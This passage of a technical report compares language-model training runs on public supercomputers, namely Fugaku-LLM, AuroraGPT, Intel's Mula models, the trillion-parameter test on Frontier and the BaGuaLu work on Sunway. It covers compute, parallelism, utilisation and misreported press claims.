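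A country planning its own model should therefore budget for several times the compute that the 6ND formula gives. The formula works well for comparing finished models and for deciding whether one crosses a legal threshold, but it leaves out the compute used in earlier attempts.

GPU-hours do not include staff time. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to BLOOM, and Microsoft developers spent many weeks on the software it needed. Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 people, plus dozens of contributors and the engineers at CSCS. Some of that effort carries over to later projects. When the Apertus 1.5 run slowed down tenfold after restarting from a checkpoint, the engineers traced the problem to a limit in the network software. They found it more quickly because they had dealt with a similar fault in the first Apertus run. CSCS has since given every Alps user access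 to its tool for checking nodes before a job starts.

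## Fugaku-LLM and AuroraGPT, smaller models on machines without Nvidia chips

BLOOM and Apertus both ran on Nvidia GPUs, which developers usually write AI software for first. Some of the largest public supercomputers have no Nvidia GPUs. Fugaku, at RIKEN in Kobe, has 158,976 nodes, each with one Fujitsu A64FX processor and no GPU. Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each. Research teams have completed language models on both machines, but only small ones. The largest of these runs took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of BLOOM's compute and roughly 1/75 of Apertus's.

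### Fugaku-LLM

Tokyo Institute of Technology, Tohoku University, Fujitsu and RIKEN began work on Fugaku-LLM in May 2023. Nagoya University, the internet company CyberAgent and the start-up Kotoba Technologies joined that August, and the partners released the model on 10 May 2024. Tokyo Tech's Japanese announcement, *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」で学習した大規模言語モデル「Fugaku-LLM」を公開* (2024), presents the project partly as a response to the worldwide GPU shortage, and as a matter of economic security.

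The project mainly aimed to develop software. In slides for Japan's science ministry, MEXT's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), the partners said they planned to work out how to train language models on Fugaku and share the methods with Japanese researchers and companies. Any models would be by-products of the tests.

Fugaku-LLM has 13 billion parameters. According to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), the team trained it on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 nodes, or 8.7 per cent of the machine. About 60 per cent of the text was Japanese, and the rest was English, mathematics and computer code. The 6ND formula gives 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, about a thirteenth of BLOOM's compute. Most Japanese companies at the time continued training open foreign models on Japanese text, but the Fugaku team started from scratch, so they knew everything that had gone into the model.

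### Moving the training software to Fugaku

The team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines two open-source packages, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Megatron splits a model across chips by tensor and pipeline parallelism, and DeepSpeed adds sharded data parallelism and other ways of saving memory. On Nvidia hardware, the software uses libraries tuned by Nvidia for its own chips to do the heavy arithmetic and exchange data. Fugaku needed replacements for those libraries. Kotoba ported Megatron-DeepSpeed to Fugaku, while Fujitsu, RIKEN and Tokyo Tech worked on making it faster.

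Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The team adapted Fugaku's multiplication library to the matrices used in language models, which made this part six times as fast. They also made communication three times as fast, focusing mainly on all-reduce, which combines the gradients from all copies of the model. Fugaku's network connects the nodes in a six-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In the new all-reduce, each node passes data only to its direct neighbours, in both directions around a ring.

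Multiplication became six times as fast and communication three times as fast, but these are only parts of the work, so the whole run gained less than sixfold. If multiplication had taken 70 per cent of the time and communication 20 per cent, the whole run would be about 3.5 times as fast, because the other 10 per cent would take as long as before.

The model was also split differently than is usual on GPU machines. At 14 bytes per parameter, training a 13-billion-parameter model takes at least 182 gigabytes of memory. A Fugaku node has 32, so one copy of the model needs at least six nodes. Since each node has one processor, tensor parallelism has to run over the network, which Dash and colleagues advised against on Frontier. This is less of a problem on Fugaku because its processors are slow relative to its network. A node can send 40.8 gigabytes per second, according to *Digital transformation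 of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021), while its processor does less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of a modern GPU.

If each copy of the model used only six nodes, 13,824 nodes would hold 2,304 copies. Even one sequence of 2,048 tokens per copy would make a batch of 4.7 million tokens, larger than the batch used to train BLOOM, a model 13 times the size. The team avoided such a large batch by spreading each copy over more nodes. In their tests, speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes.

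### Length and utilisation of the Fugaku run

The partners did not announce how long the training took or what utilisation it reached. Tokyo Tech says only that Fugaku's processors could now train a large language model in a realistic time. The slides give a basis for an estimate, as they show that training ran at 10 per cent of theoretical peak when the project began and 25 per cent by September 2023, with a goal of 50 per cent.

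These percentages appear to refer to the 32-bit peak, 6.76 trillion operations per second per node, because the team used that figure in its forecasts. At 25 per cent utilisation, 13,824 nodes would deliver 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and train Fugaku-LLM in about 15 days. Training would take five weeks at 10 per cent and about a week at 50 per cent. Restarts and queueing would add time in each case.

Fugaku-LLM's 15 days of training on 13,824 nodes came to almost 5 million node-hours. That is more than four times the GPU-hours of BLOOM, although BLOOM's training took 13 times as much compute. One A100 in the BLOOM run therefore did as much useful work as about 60 Fugaku nodes. Fujitsu designed the A64FX for scientific simulation, and its 16-bit peak is only twice its 32-bit peak. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 73 times the A64FX's 13.5 trillion. The H100 figure in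 MEXT's slides is twice as high because it is for sparse matrices. At 25 per cent of its 32-bit peak, all of Fugaku would match fewer than 900 of the chips that trained Apertus.

Japan also had public machines with GPUs. According to the slides, the resources of a Japanese study group on language models included 480 A100s for 60 days on ABCI, a machine of the national institute AIST. At the BLOOM run's average rate per GPU, that would provide about eight times the compute of Fugaku-LLM. An abstract for a later talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, describes pretraining by Japanese researchers on Fugaku, ABCI, commercial clouds and a Tokyo machine called TSUBAME.

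### How good Fugaku-LLM was

Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories. Tokyo Tech calls this the best result of any open model produced in Japan and trained on original data. That claim doesn't cover closed models or the many Japanese models built on foreign ones. The announcement also highlights a score of 9.18 for the humanities and social sciences. If the eight categories count equally, the other seven averaged about 5.

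The partners finished training Fugaku-LLM, and its parameters are on Hugging Face's *Fugaku-LLM-13B* page under a licence that permits commercial use. They chose 13 billion parameters partly because larger models are expensive to use.

### Could all of Fugaku train a 150-billion-parameter model?

Fugaku-LLM's training used less than a tenth of Fugaku. *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN*, an article on the technology site The Next Platform, suggests that with the whole machine the team could train a model with "maybe 150 billion parameters" on perhaps 4.37 trillion tokens, if it could find the text. The full machine has 11.5 times as many nodes as the training used, so the article multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by 11.5.

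Training compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so a model with 11.5 times as many of each as Fugaku-LLM would need about 130 times as much compute, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the time it took to train Fugaku-LLM, the full machine could supply only 11.5 times as much compute, assuming perfect scaling. That is 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than BLOOM's total. It would be enough to train a model with 150 billion parameters on the original 380 billion tokens, or one with 13 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Increasing both in equal proportion gives a model with about 44 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens.

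The article sets no time limit, so its model could be trained on a longer schedule. At 25 per cent utilisation, training would take all of Fugaku about 170 days without interruption, and every other project on the machine would have to stop. The team also considered a much larger run, GPT-4, which they estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They estimated that Fugaku would need 1,312 days, more than three and a half years, and expected that OpenAI had needed about 90 days with 25,000 A100s.

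Finding enough Japanese text would also have been difficult. Keeping the same share of Japanese in 4.37 trillion tokens would require about 2.6 trillion Japanese tokens. The slides list roughly 2 trillion across all known sources, some of which overlap, with question marks beside the two largest.

### The trillion-parameter announcement for Aurora

Argonne's language model project attracted much grander claims from the start. When Aurora first entered the TOP500 list, Afifi-Sabet's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that scientists were training a trillion-parameter model called ScienceGPT, also known as AuroraGPT. The headline said that training had just begun, but according to the article, the work was limited to 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, and Intel and Argonne were only testing on 64.

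Those 64 nodes have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, but they are far too slow to train one. Each node has six GPUs, and each GPU consists of two tiles that software treats as separate GPUs, so 64 nodes have 768 tiles. Running at a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need nearly five years to train such a model on 2 trillion tokens. Even 256 nodes would need more than a year. The announced plan therefore depended on using far more of Aurora later.

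The project's own description is more modest. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, a case study by the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, gives a range from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, with about 2 trillion training tokens for each model. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than Apertus. In a September 2025 slide presentation, also titled *AuroraGPT*, Argonne computer scientist Thakur (2025) described a gradual increase in model size "from 7B, 70B, etc."

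The completed runs are smaller than all of these plans except the first step. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), a talk by one of the two leaders of the training work, reports a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with 64 nodes. A newer 2-billion-parameter model had reached 7 trillion tokens in two stable runs, on 256 and 520 nodes. By the 6ND formula, each model needs 8.4 × 10²² FLOP per run.

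Argonne's actual runs used less than 1 per cent of the compute at the European threshold for systemic risk. The parameter count in the press report, with an assumed 2 trillion tokens, would imply a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above that threshold. Even when a project is real, an announced parameter count is weak evidence of capacity, because it is usually a goal published without the number of tokens, the number of chips or the time available.

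The AuroraGPT runs used between 0.6 and 5 per cent of Aurora's nodes, so their low total does not reflect the machine's full speed. Foreman also reports that a weather model called AERIS sustained about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in training across almost all of Aurora. At that rate, 8.4 × 10²² operations would take less than two and a half hours.

### Indexing the data and stabilising the runs

AuroraGPT's training text comes from many collections, including scientific papers, Wikipedia, discussion sites and computer code. Each batch has to contain them in fixed proportions, so before training the software builds an index that records which piece of which file belongs in each batch. The original program built the index sequentially on a single device, which took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens. On a large job, thousands of tiles could sit idle during that time.

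The wait was especially disruptive during debugging, because the team might wait another hour after each correction to the data pipeline to see whether it worked. Foreman's team cut the time to about two minutes by spreading the indexing over many devices that worked independently. This did not make the training steps faster, but it let the developers test changes much more often.

The team based the 7-billion-parameter model on Meta's Llama 3 design but changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Intel's chips. Parameters trained for one set of layer sizes do not fit another, so the team must have trained a new model rather than continued training Meta's. Foreman describes the project's training as "entirely from scratch". Thakur lists a general text collection called Dolma at 2 trillion tokens, which matches the length of the run, while the much larger collection of scientific papers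 was still being prepared.

Aurora's hardware and software were new, and common AI frameworks lacked built-in support for its chips. According to Foreman, the main difficulties included network performance and the stability of the file system, which other users' jobs also affected. Unexpected faults appeared as the number of nodes grew, much as they had on Alps. ALCF reports that the first training runs were also unstable. Thakur describes work on detecting spikes in the training loss automatically and choosing an earlier checkpoint to restart from.

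The timing also held back large runs, because Argonne did not open Aurora to the wider research community until January 2025, more than a year after the trillion-parameter reports. By then Aurora had taken first place on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that uses low-precision arithmetic, as AI does. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) quotes the project's leader, Rick Stevens, calling language models for science "a big target for Aurora". ALCF's annual report for 2024 already included the completed 2-trillion-token run, so the team had trained the model while the machine was still being brought into service.

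### AuroraGPT in 2026

AuroraGPT was still active in 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory had not announced a model near the upper end of its planned range. The laboratory's *About AuroraGPT* describes the project's aims and its eight working groups. The project's recent papers, listed in the laboratory's *Publications*, cover topics such as training algorithms, extracting text from scientific documents and evaluating models. This work would be useful for a larger model, but it is not evidence that the team has trained one.

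Argonne's internal research budget funds the project, according to Thakur. Its computing time comes at least partly through INCITE, the Department of Energy's yearly competition for time on its largest machines, and ALCF lists it as an INCITE project led by Stevens. Pretraining has used most of that computing time.

Researchers can use the finished models through Argonne's inference service, which runs language models on the laboratory's computers. In September 2025 it offered four versions of AuroraGPT, including some trained to follow instructions, but only to people at Argonne and users of its computing facility. In May 2026 Argonne opened a service to researchers across the country that included AuroraGPT and models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). ALCF's *Megatron-DeepSpeed* page gives instructions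 for running the training code, so other Aurora users can build on it.

In 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy started another effort to build a scientific model, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, and unveiled Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee AI. The department calls Genesis-Science-1 its first open-weight model for scientific research, meaning that anyone can download the parameters.

### Intel's Mula models

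The best evidence about language model training on Aurora comes from a separate project by Intel. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's engineers used 256 nodes to train two models on 4 trillion tokens each. Mula-1B is an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B-A1B is a mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.3 billion. Both therefore took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train, but the mixture of experts averaged 67.0 per cent on nine standard tests, compared with 60.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

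The Allen Institute for AI had already trained OLMoE, with the same design and data, on Nvidia GPUs. Comparing the two models gave a direct check of Intel's chips and software, where an arithmetic fault could make a model worse without stopping the run. OLMoE averaged 68.5 per cent after about 30 per cent more training, and the two models' scores rose similarly. The remaining difference is small enough for the extra training to explain. Neither AuroraGPT nor Fugaku-LLM has a published comparison this closely matched.

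| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Nodes | Share of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²² FLOP | 13,824 | 8.7% |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 64 | 0.6% |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP per run | 256 and 520 | 2.4% and 4.9% |
| Mula-1B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 256 | 2.4% |
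| Mula-7B-A1B | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 256 | 2.4% |

Intel also started training three larger mixture-of-experts models, with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but stopped each after 100 billion tokens because the aim was to show that the software could handle models this large. The largest uses 10 billion parameters per token, so its training took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the compute of the small completed models.

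One copy of this model occupies 96 tiles. The software divides the model's layers among eight nodes and spreads the experts over the 12 tiles within each node, which is called expert parallelism. The small model has 64 experts, which cannot be split evenly among 12 tiles, but the larger ones have 96, 144 and 240, which can. The number of experts is easy to adjust in a new design but harder to change when a team wants to continue training an existing model.

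Vooturi and colleagues increased the number of tiles for the largest model from 384 to 12,288, almost a tenth of Aurora's tiles, and kept about 90 per cent of the original efficiency. The batch grew with the number of tiles, so each tile had about the same amount of work. This is an easier test than the one on Alps, where the engineers divided a fixed amount of work among more chips and kept 80 per cent of the efficiency.

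Getting good speed from Intel's chips took a lot of programming. A standard open-source version of the mixture-of-experts design ran poorly, and new code for the experts and for updating the parameters made training 1.35 to 1.71 times as fast. The engineers also found it quicker to send every token to all 12 tiles in a node than only where it was needed. This moved more data, but Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern much better.

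Fujitsu's engineers had done similar work on Fugaku. In both cases the chip's manufacturer helped to rewrite basic parts of the training software, and a university team without that help would probably have needed much longer. Even perfect software could not make up for the low peak of Fugaku's processor, but the work can be worthwhile on Aurora, where a single GPU has about 60 times the 16-bit peak of a Fugaku node.

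## The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

The models that researchers completed on Fugaku and Aurora had at most 13 billion parameters. In December 2023, Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported tests of a 1-trillion-parameter model on Frontier. They spread the model across 3,072 of its GPUs and measured its speed over ten training steps. The test ended there as planned, without producing a usable language model, and nobody trained the model further. The abstract of the published version gives the test's length as "tens of iterations". A full run on 20 trillion tokens would need more than a million steps at the largest batch size they knew of.

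### Moving the software to AMD chips

The team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, the same package that Kotoba ported to Fugaku. Much of its code is in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on AMD chips, so Dash and colleagues converted this code with an AMD tool called hipify. DeepSpeed also normally compiles some of its components when a training job starts. This failed with AMD's software, so the team compiled them in advance and turned off compilation at startup.

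AMD's developers helped supply replacements for missing Nvidia libraries, including one for mixed-precision arithmetic. The team also adapted FlashAttention, which calculates part of each layer with far less memory traffic, and this raised throughput by up to 30 per cent. A plug-in that Amazon had written for its own cloud made communication between Frontier's nodes more stable.

### Fitting the model into memory

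The team gives two figures for the memory that a trillion-parameter model needs, a minimum of 14 terabytes and a higher figure of 24. Lockwood could not find an explanation for the extra 10 terabytes. He noted that other researchers count 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total, because the usual training method keeps two running averages for each parameter instead of one. The final layout had enough memory for any of these figures, since each copy of the model used 512 GPUs with a combined 33 terabytes or so.

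Those 512 GPUs form 64 pipeline stages. Each stage is one Frontier node and holds two of the model's 128 layers, which tensor parallelism splits across the node's eight GPUs. The model is divided this way because connections within a node are faster than those between nodes. Two GPUs on the same card can exchange 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and GPUs on different cards in a node can exchange about half that. Between nodes, the rate drops to 25 gigabytes per second.

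In a trial with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, splitting layers across fewer GPUs was faster. The trillion-parameter model was hard to split across fewer than eight, because two of its layers take about 220 gigabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. Eight GPUs would hold 28 gigabytes each, while four would hold 55 each, leaving little of a GPU's 64 gigabytes for anything else.

### The automated search

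The team first searched for good settings with DeepHyper, a program that tries combinations and uses the results to choose the next ones. They applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 nodes. Each trial reserved 16 nodes for up to 20 minutes, and the program varied the number of pipeline stages, tensor split, micro-batch size and a few other settings. Many trials ran out of memory, but this happened less often as the search went on. Micro-batch size affected speed most, followed by the tensor split and the number of pipeline stages.

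In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, Prasanna Balaprakash, the laboratory's director of AI programmes, calls this automation one of the highlights of the work. But the search's best result was only about 22 trillion operations per second per GPU, and the team later reached 69 trillion with a model of the same size. The search showed which settings mattered, but the engineers still had to work out the final ones, which lay outside the range the program had explored. The program had tried only five or ten micro-batches per step, each containing 4 to 20 sequences. With 16 pipeline stages and ten micro-batches, GPUs would spend one and a half times as long idle as working. The final version sent 640 micro-batches of one sequence each through the pipeline, which almost eliminated the idle time.

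### Speed and scaling

| Parameters | Operations per second per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak | GPUs in largest scaling test | Strong-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 trillion | 38.4% | – | – |
| 175 billion | 69.2 trillion | 36.1% | 1,024 | 89.9% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 32.0% | 3,072 | 87.1% |

The team also reported 100 per cent weak-scaling efficiency for the two larger models, meaning that speed per GPU stayed the same as the amount of work grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. They ran the trillion-parameter model on 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 GPUs, which hold two, four and six copies of the model, and gave each copy 1,600 sequences per step.

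The strong-scaling test more closely resembled a real training run, where the batch cannot grow indefinitely. The team fixed the batch at about 8,000 sequences, so adding copies of the model reduced the work per copy. At 3,072 GPUs, the trillion-parameter model lost 13 per cent of its speed per GPU. The pipeline formula accounts for only three or four of those 13 points, and communication probably caused most of the rest.

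Feiyi Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the efficiency was "decent but not decent enough" because about 70 per cent of the computing power had gone unused. This is a harsh judgement by the standards of large training runs, since BLOOM and Apertus reached 34 and 31 per cent utilisation on Nvidia chips.

Ten steps are too few to show whether the model would have kept learning, or whether it would have had loss spikes or the other problems that appear after days or weeks. The team used float16, the number format that BigScience's engineers blamed for the collapse of their 104-billion-parameter model. This would be easy to change, since Frontier's chips also support bfloat16.

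### The "8 per cent of Frontier" headlines

Press reports wrongly described the test as a completed model. Data Center Knowledge's *AI's New Frontier* (2024) reported that researchers had trained a model the size of ChatGPT on 8 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* used the same percentage in its headline. The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* described the engineering accurately but said that Frontier had "just trained" the model.

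The percentage is also wrong. The test used 1,536 cards in 384 nodes, or about 4 per cent of Frontier. The error comes from dividing 3,072 GPUs by 37,888 cards, but the software counts each card as two GPUs.

According to Oak Ridge's announcement, the training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens of test data, and Wang said that the team had not come close to completing a model. The laboratory said the test used a ten-thousandth of the data needed, which implies a full run of 1 trillion tokens. If a full run took 20 trillion tokens, the test data would be one part in 200,000. By the 6ND formula, the test took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Fugaku-LLM.

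Lockwood criticised the headlines but still thought the work was important. Researchers had already used very large models as speed tests, running a 30-trillion-parameter model in a similar way on 512 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, and AI companies already knew the methods. Lockwood thought the new result was that a machine without any Nvidia hardware could run this kind of training efficiently, mostly with existing software. He also concluded that Frontier's network was as capable as the type common in Nvidia clusters, though later tests with mixtures of experts suggest that this was too optimistic.

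### How long a full run would take

Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within the range of a leading run in late 2026. At 61.2 trillion FLOP/s each, 3,072 GPUs deliver a total of 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and would need about 20 years to complete the training.

Lockwood counts 75,264 GPUs in Frontier. If all of them ran at the measured speed, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 300 days. Training on 1 trillion tokens would take 15 days on the whole machine or a year on 3,072 GPUs. That shorter run would need about as much compute as Apertus, but would probably produce a poor model for its size because it would use only one token per parameter.

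These times could be too short by a quarter. Dash and colleagues report the number of operations the hardware performed and say this is close to the number the model needed. But their settings recompute activations, as BLOOM's did. If the 61.2 trillion operations per second include full recomputation, the useful speed was about 46 trillion, and training would take 400 days rather than 300.

### Why the whole machine would be slower

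Frontier has room for 147 copies of the model. In the test, each copy processed 1,600 sequences per step. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, the length the team uses in its batch calculation, each copy would process 3.3 million tokens per step, and all 147 would process about 480 million. The software would adjust the parameters only after processing all of these tokens, roughly once every ten minutes.

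The largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of in training an open model was 16 million tokens. Since the total number of tokens is fixed, larger batches mean fewer parameter updates. Developers can compensate by making each update bigger, but this can make the loss diverge. The team calls this risk a major challenge in using a large part of Frontier.

If the batch stays at 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 sequences, each of the 147 model copies would get about 54 micro-batches for 64 pipeline stages. The last micro-batch would enter the pipeline before the first reached the end, so the GPUs would never all be busy at once. Idle time would be (64 − 1)/54, or 117 per cent of working time, compared with 4 per cent in the speed test. Training would run at slightly less than half the measured speed and take about 630 days instead of 300.

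Training on half of Frontier would take about 920 days under the same limit. Using the whole machine would therefore be only about one and a half times as fast, and it would leave no GPUs for other projects.

These figures assume that nothing breaks. The BLOOM run lost one or two of its 384 GPUs each week. At that rate, a run on 75,264 GPUs would lose one or two an hour. Frontier's real failure rate may be quite different, but the engineers would have to save checkpoints quickly and often, and keep spare nodes ready.

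### Reducing the idle time

One remedy is an interleaved schedule, in which each GPU holds several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. Each micro-batch then passes through every GPU more than once, which shortens the wait at the start and end of each step. With v groups per GPU, idle time falls to (p − 1)/(mv) of working time. Each stage in the Frontier layout has only two layers, so v can be at most two, which gives an idle time of 58 per cent of working time. The true gain would be smaller, because with fewer micro-batches than stages, the first GPUs run out of work before the first micro-batch returns to them.

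*Piper* (Dash and Wang, 2026) also lists newer "zero-bubble" schedules, which split the backward pass into two calculations. The previous stage is waiting for the result of the first. The second, which computes the adjustments to a GPU's own parameters, can wait, so the software runs it when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

A larger batch would also help, if the model could learn well from it. The table shows how these choices affect the length of the 20-trillion-token run on all of Frontier, assuming the measured speed and no failures.

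| Tokens per step | Micro-batches per copy | Idle time as share of working time | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 million, as in the speed test | 1,600 | 4% | 300 days |
| 64 million | 213 | 30% | 380 days |
| 16 million, interleaved | 54 | at least 58% | at least 460 days |
| 16 million | 54 | 117% | 630 days |

GPUs with more memory would reduce the problem by allowing fewer pipeline stages. On Frontier, the most effective change is to choose a model that needs less arithmetic, as the laboratory's researchers did in their later work on mixtures of experts.

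### Models completed on Frontier

Oak Ridge researchers had finished smaller models on Frontier before the trillion-parameter test. Yin, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *FORGE*, released 13 models trained on scientific papers. They include small models for separate fields, such as biology and physics, and general models in three sizes (1.44, 13 and 22.4 billion parameters). The researchers trained the largest on 257 billion tokens from a collection of more than 200 million articles.

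FORGE is a useful check on the speed test because its largest model has the same number of layers and the same layer width as the 22-billion-parameter model in that study. OLCF's *FORGE*, a document by the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier, gives a speed of 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes, at which training takes 11 days. This speed is equivalent to 34 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, less than half of what Dash and colleagues measured in their later test. An estimate based on their figure would have put the FORGE run at about five days. The two teams used different training software, so the gap does not show exactly how much speed is lost in a long run.

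OLCF has since turned FORGE into one of the benchmarks for OLCF-6, the project to buy Frontier's successor. The rules require training on all 257 billion tokens, and OLCF suggests a maximum final loss of 1.67, so a manufacturer cannot do well just by running a few fast steps. In another project, Yin, Bose and colleagues trained models for materials science to compare different designs under the same conditions (*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*).

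A later run used more of Frontier than the trillion-parameter test did. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 795 billion tokens with 4,096 GPUs. Huginn passes text through the same block of layers an average of 32 times before it predicts a token, so training it took about as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The total was roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40 per cent of BLOOM's.

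Huginn's developers trained it in 21 jobs of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024. They kept the learning rate constant so they could add another job whenever Frontier had room, much as the Apertus team did on Alps. Each GPU sustained 52 to 64 trillion operations per second, or 27 to 33 per cent of peak, which is close to the figure from the trillion-parameter test. This is good evidence that thousands of Frontier's GPUs can sustain such a speed for days.

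It was a much easier model to distribute, however, because a complete copy fitted on each GPU, so the run needed no tensor or pipeline parallelism. Even so, the GPUs reached 109 trillion operations per second in a single node but only about half that in the full run. The developers also had to write their own data-parallel software to avoid a fault in communication between the AMD chips. With one sequence of 4,096 tokens per GPU, the batch was already 16 million tokens, and adding more GPUs in the same way would have made it larger.

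| Completed model | Machine | GPUs | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, 22.4 billion parameters | Frontier | 1,024 | 257 billion | 3.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | Frontier | 4,096 | 795 billion | about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| RedPajama-INCITE, 7 billion parameters | Summit | 3,072 | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The last model in the table was trained on Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge. *RedPajama* (2024) describes training it on the same number of GPUs as the trillion-parameter test, although these were Nvidia V100s, a much older chip. The developers had to recompile PyTorch from scratch for Summit's IBM processors. The run used about 70 times as much compute as the trillion-parameter test but received far less attention.

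Researchers have also tried joining Frontier to other public machines. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Frontier, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands, using 5 billion tokens. Such a run takes only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One obstacle was that Frontier's nodes reach the internet through a proxy server, which cut off long-lasting connections.

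### Later tests with mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts need less arithmetic but more communication. In every layer, the software has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and bring the results back. This kind of exchange among all the GPUs in a group is called an all-to-all.

In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a 545-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 1,024 Frontier GPUs. The GPUs delivered a total of 10.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only about 5 per cent of their peak. Beyond 256 GPUs, all-to-all exchanges took more than ten times as long as usual. The team suspected that traffic between racks and congestion from other users' jobs caused the slowdown. They had already cut the amount of data considerably by sending each token to a node only once, even when several of the token's experts were there.

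Dash and Wang then reorganised the work to avoid long-distance exchanges. In Piper, the GPUs that hold one layer's experts sit in the same node or in nodes on the same network switch, and pipeline parallelism connects these groups. With this layout they ran a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs at 33 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 17 per cent of peak. The model's layer sizes imply that each token uses about 17 billion parameters. Speed per GPU fell by 27 per cent as the number of GPUs rose from 64 to 1,024, so the network still slowed the work.

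Both studies were scaling tests, and neither team trained its largest model to completion. The U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis-Science-1 could become a larger public successor. In its 2026 call for contributions, the department invited infrastructure providers to offer more training capacity.

Training a trillion-parameter model to completion no longer requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount Dash and colleagues had in mind. Dash and Wang list Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion. Its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is a fortieth of the earlier figure and about half as much as Apertus. At Piper's measured speed, 1,024 Frontier GPUs would need 2.8 years to train it, and 3,072 would need 11 months with perfect scaling. The real run would probably take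 longer, because Kimi K2 has many small experts, and such models ran more slowly in the Piper tests than models with a few large experts.

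## Whole-machine training tests on China's Sunway and Argonne's Aurora

Two teams have tested training on nearly all of a public supercomputer, whereas the trillion-parameter test on Frontier used about 4 per cent of that machine. Chinese researchers ran very large mixture-of-experts models on up to 96,000 nodes of the New Generation Sunway, or OceanLight, and Argonne researchers ran a weather model on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. Both tests passed 1 EFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations per second), but neither produced a usable language model.

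### BaGuaLu and the Sunway chip

Ma, He and colleagues presented the Chinese work in *BAGUALU* at a conference in April 2022, a few weeks after BLOOM's training began in France. The team came mainly from Tsinghua University, Zhejiang Lab and Alibaba's research academy. BaGuaLu is their training software, not a model.

Each Sunway node has 96 gigabytes of memory and one SW26010 Pro processor. The processor has six groups of cores, each with one managing core and 64 computing cores arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. That makes 390 cores per node and about 37 million across the 96,000 nodes in the test. According to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), the chip has a 16-bit peak of 55.3 TFLOP/s, four times its 64-bit peak. Its 16-bit peak is about four times that of a Fugaku node but only an eighteenth of an H100's. Together, the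 nodes have a 16-bit peak of 5.3 EFLOP/s.

The network connects nodes in groups of 256, and each group has only 48 links to the rest of the machine. If every node in a group sends data outside it at the same time, each gets 3/16 of the bandwidth it would have inside the group.

### Expert and data parallelism on a slow network

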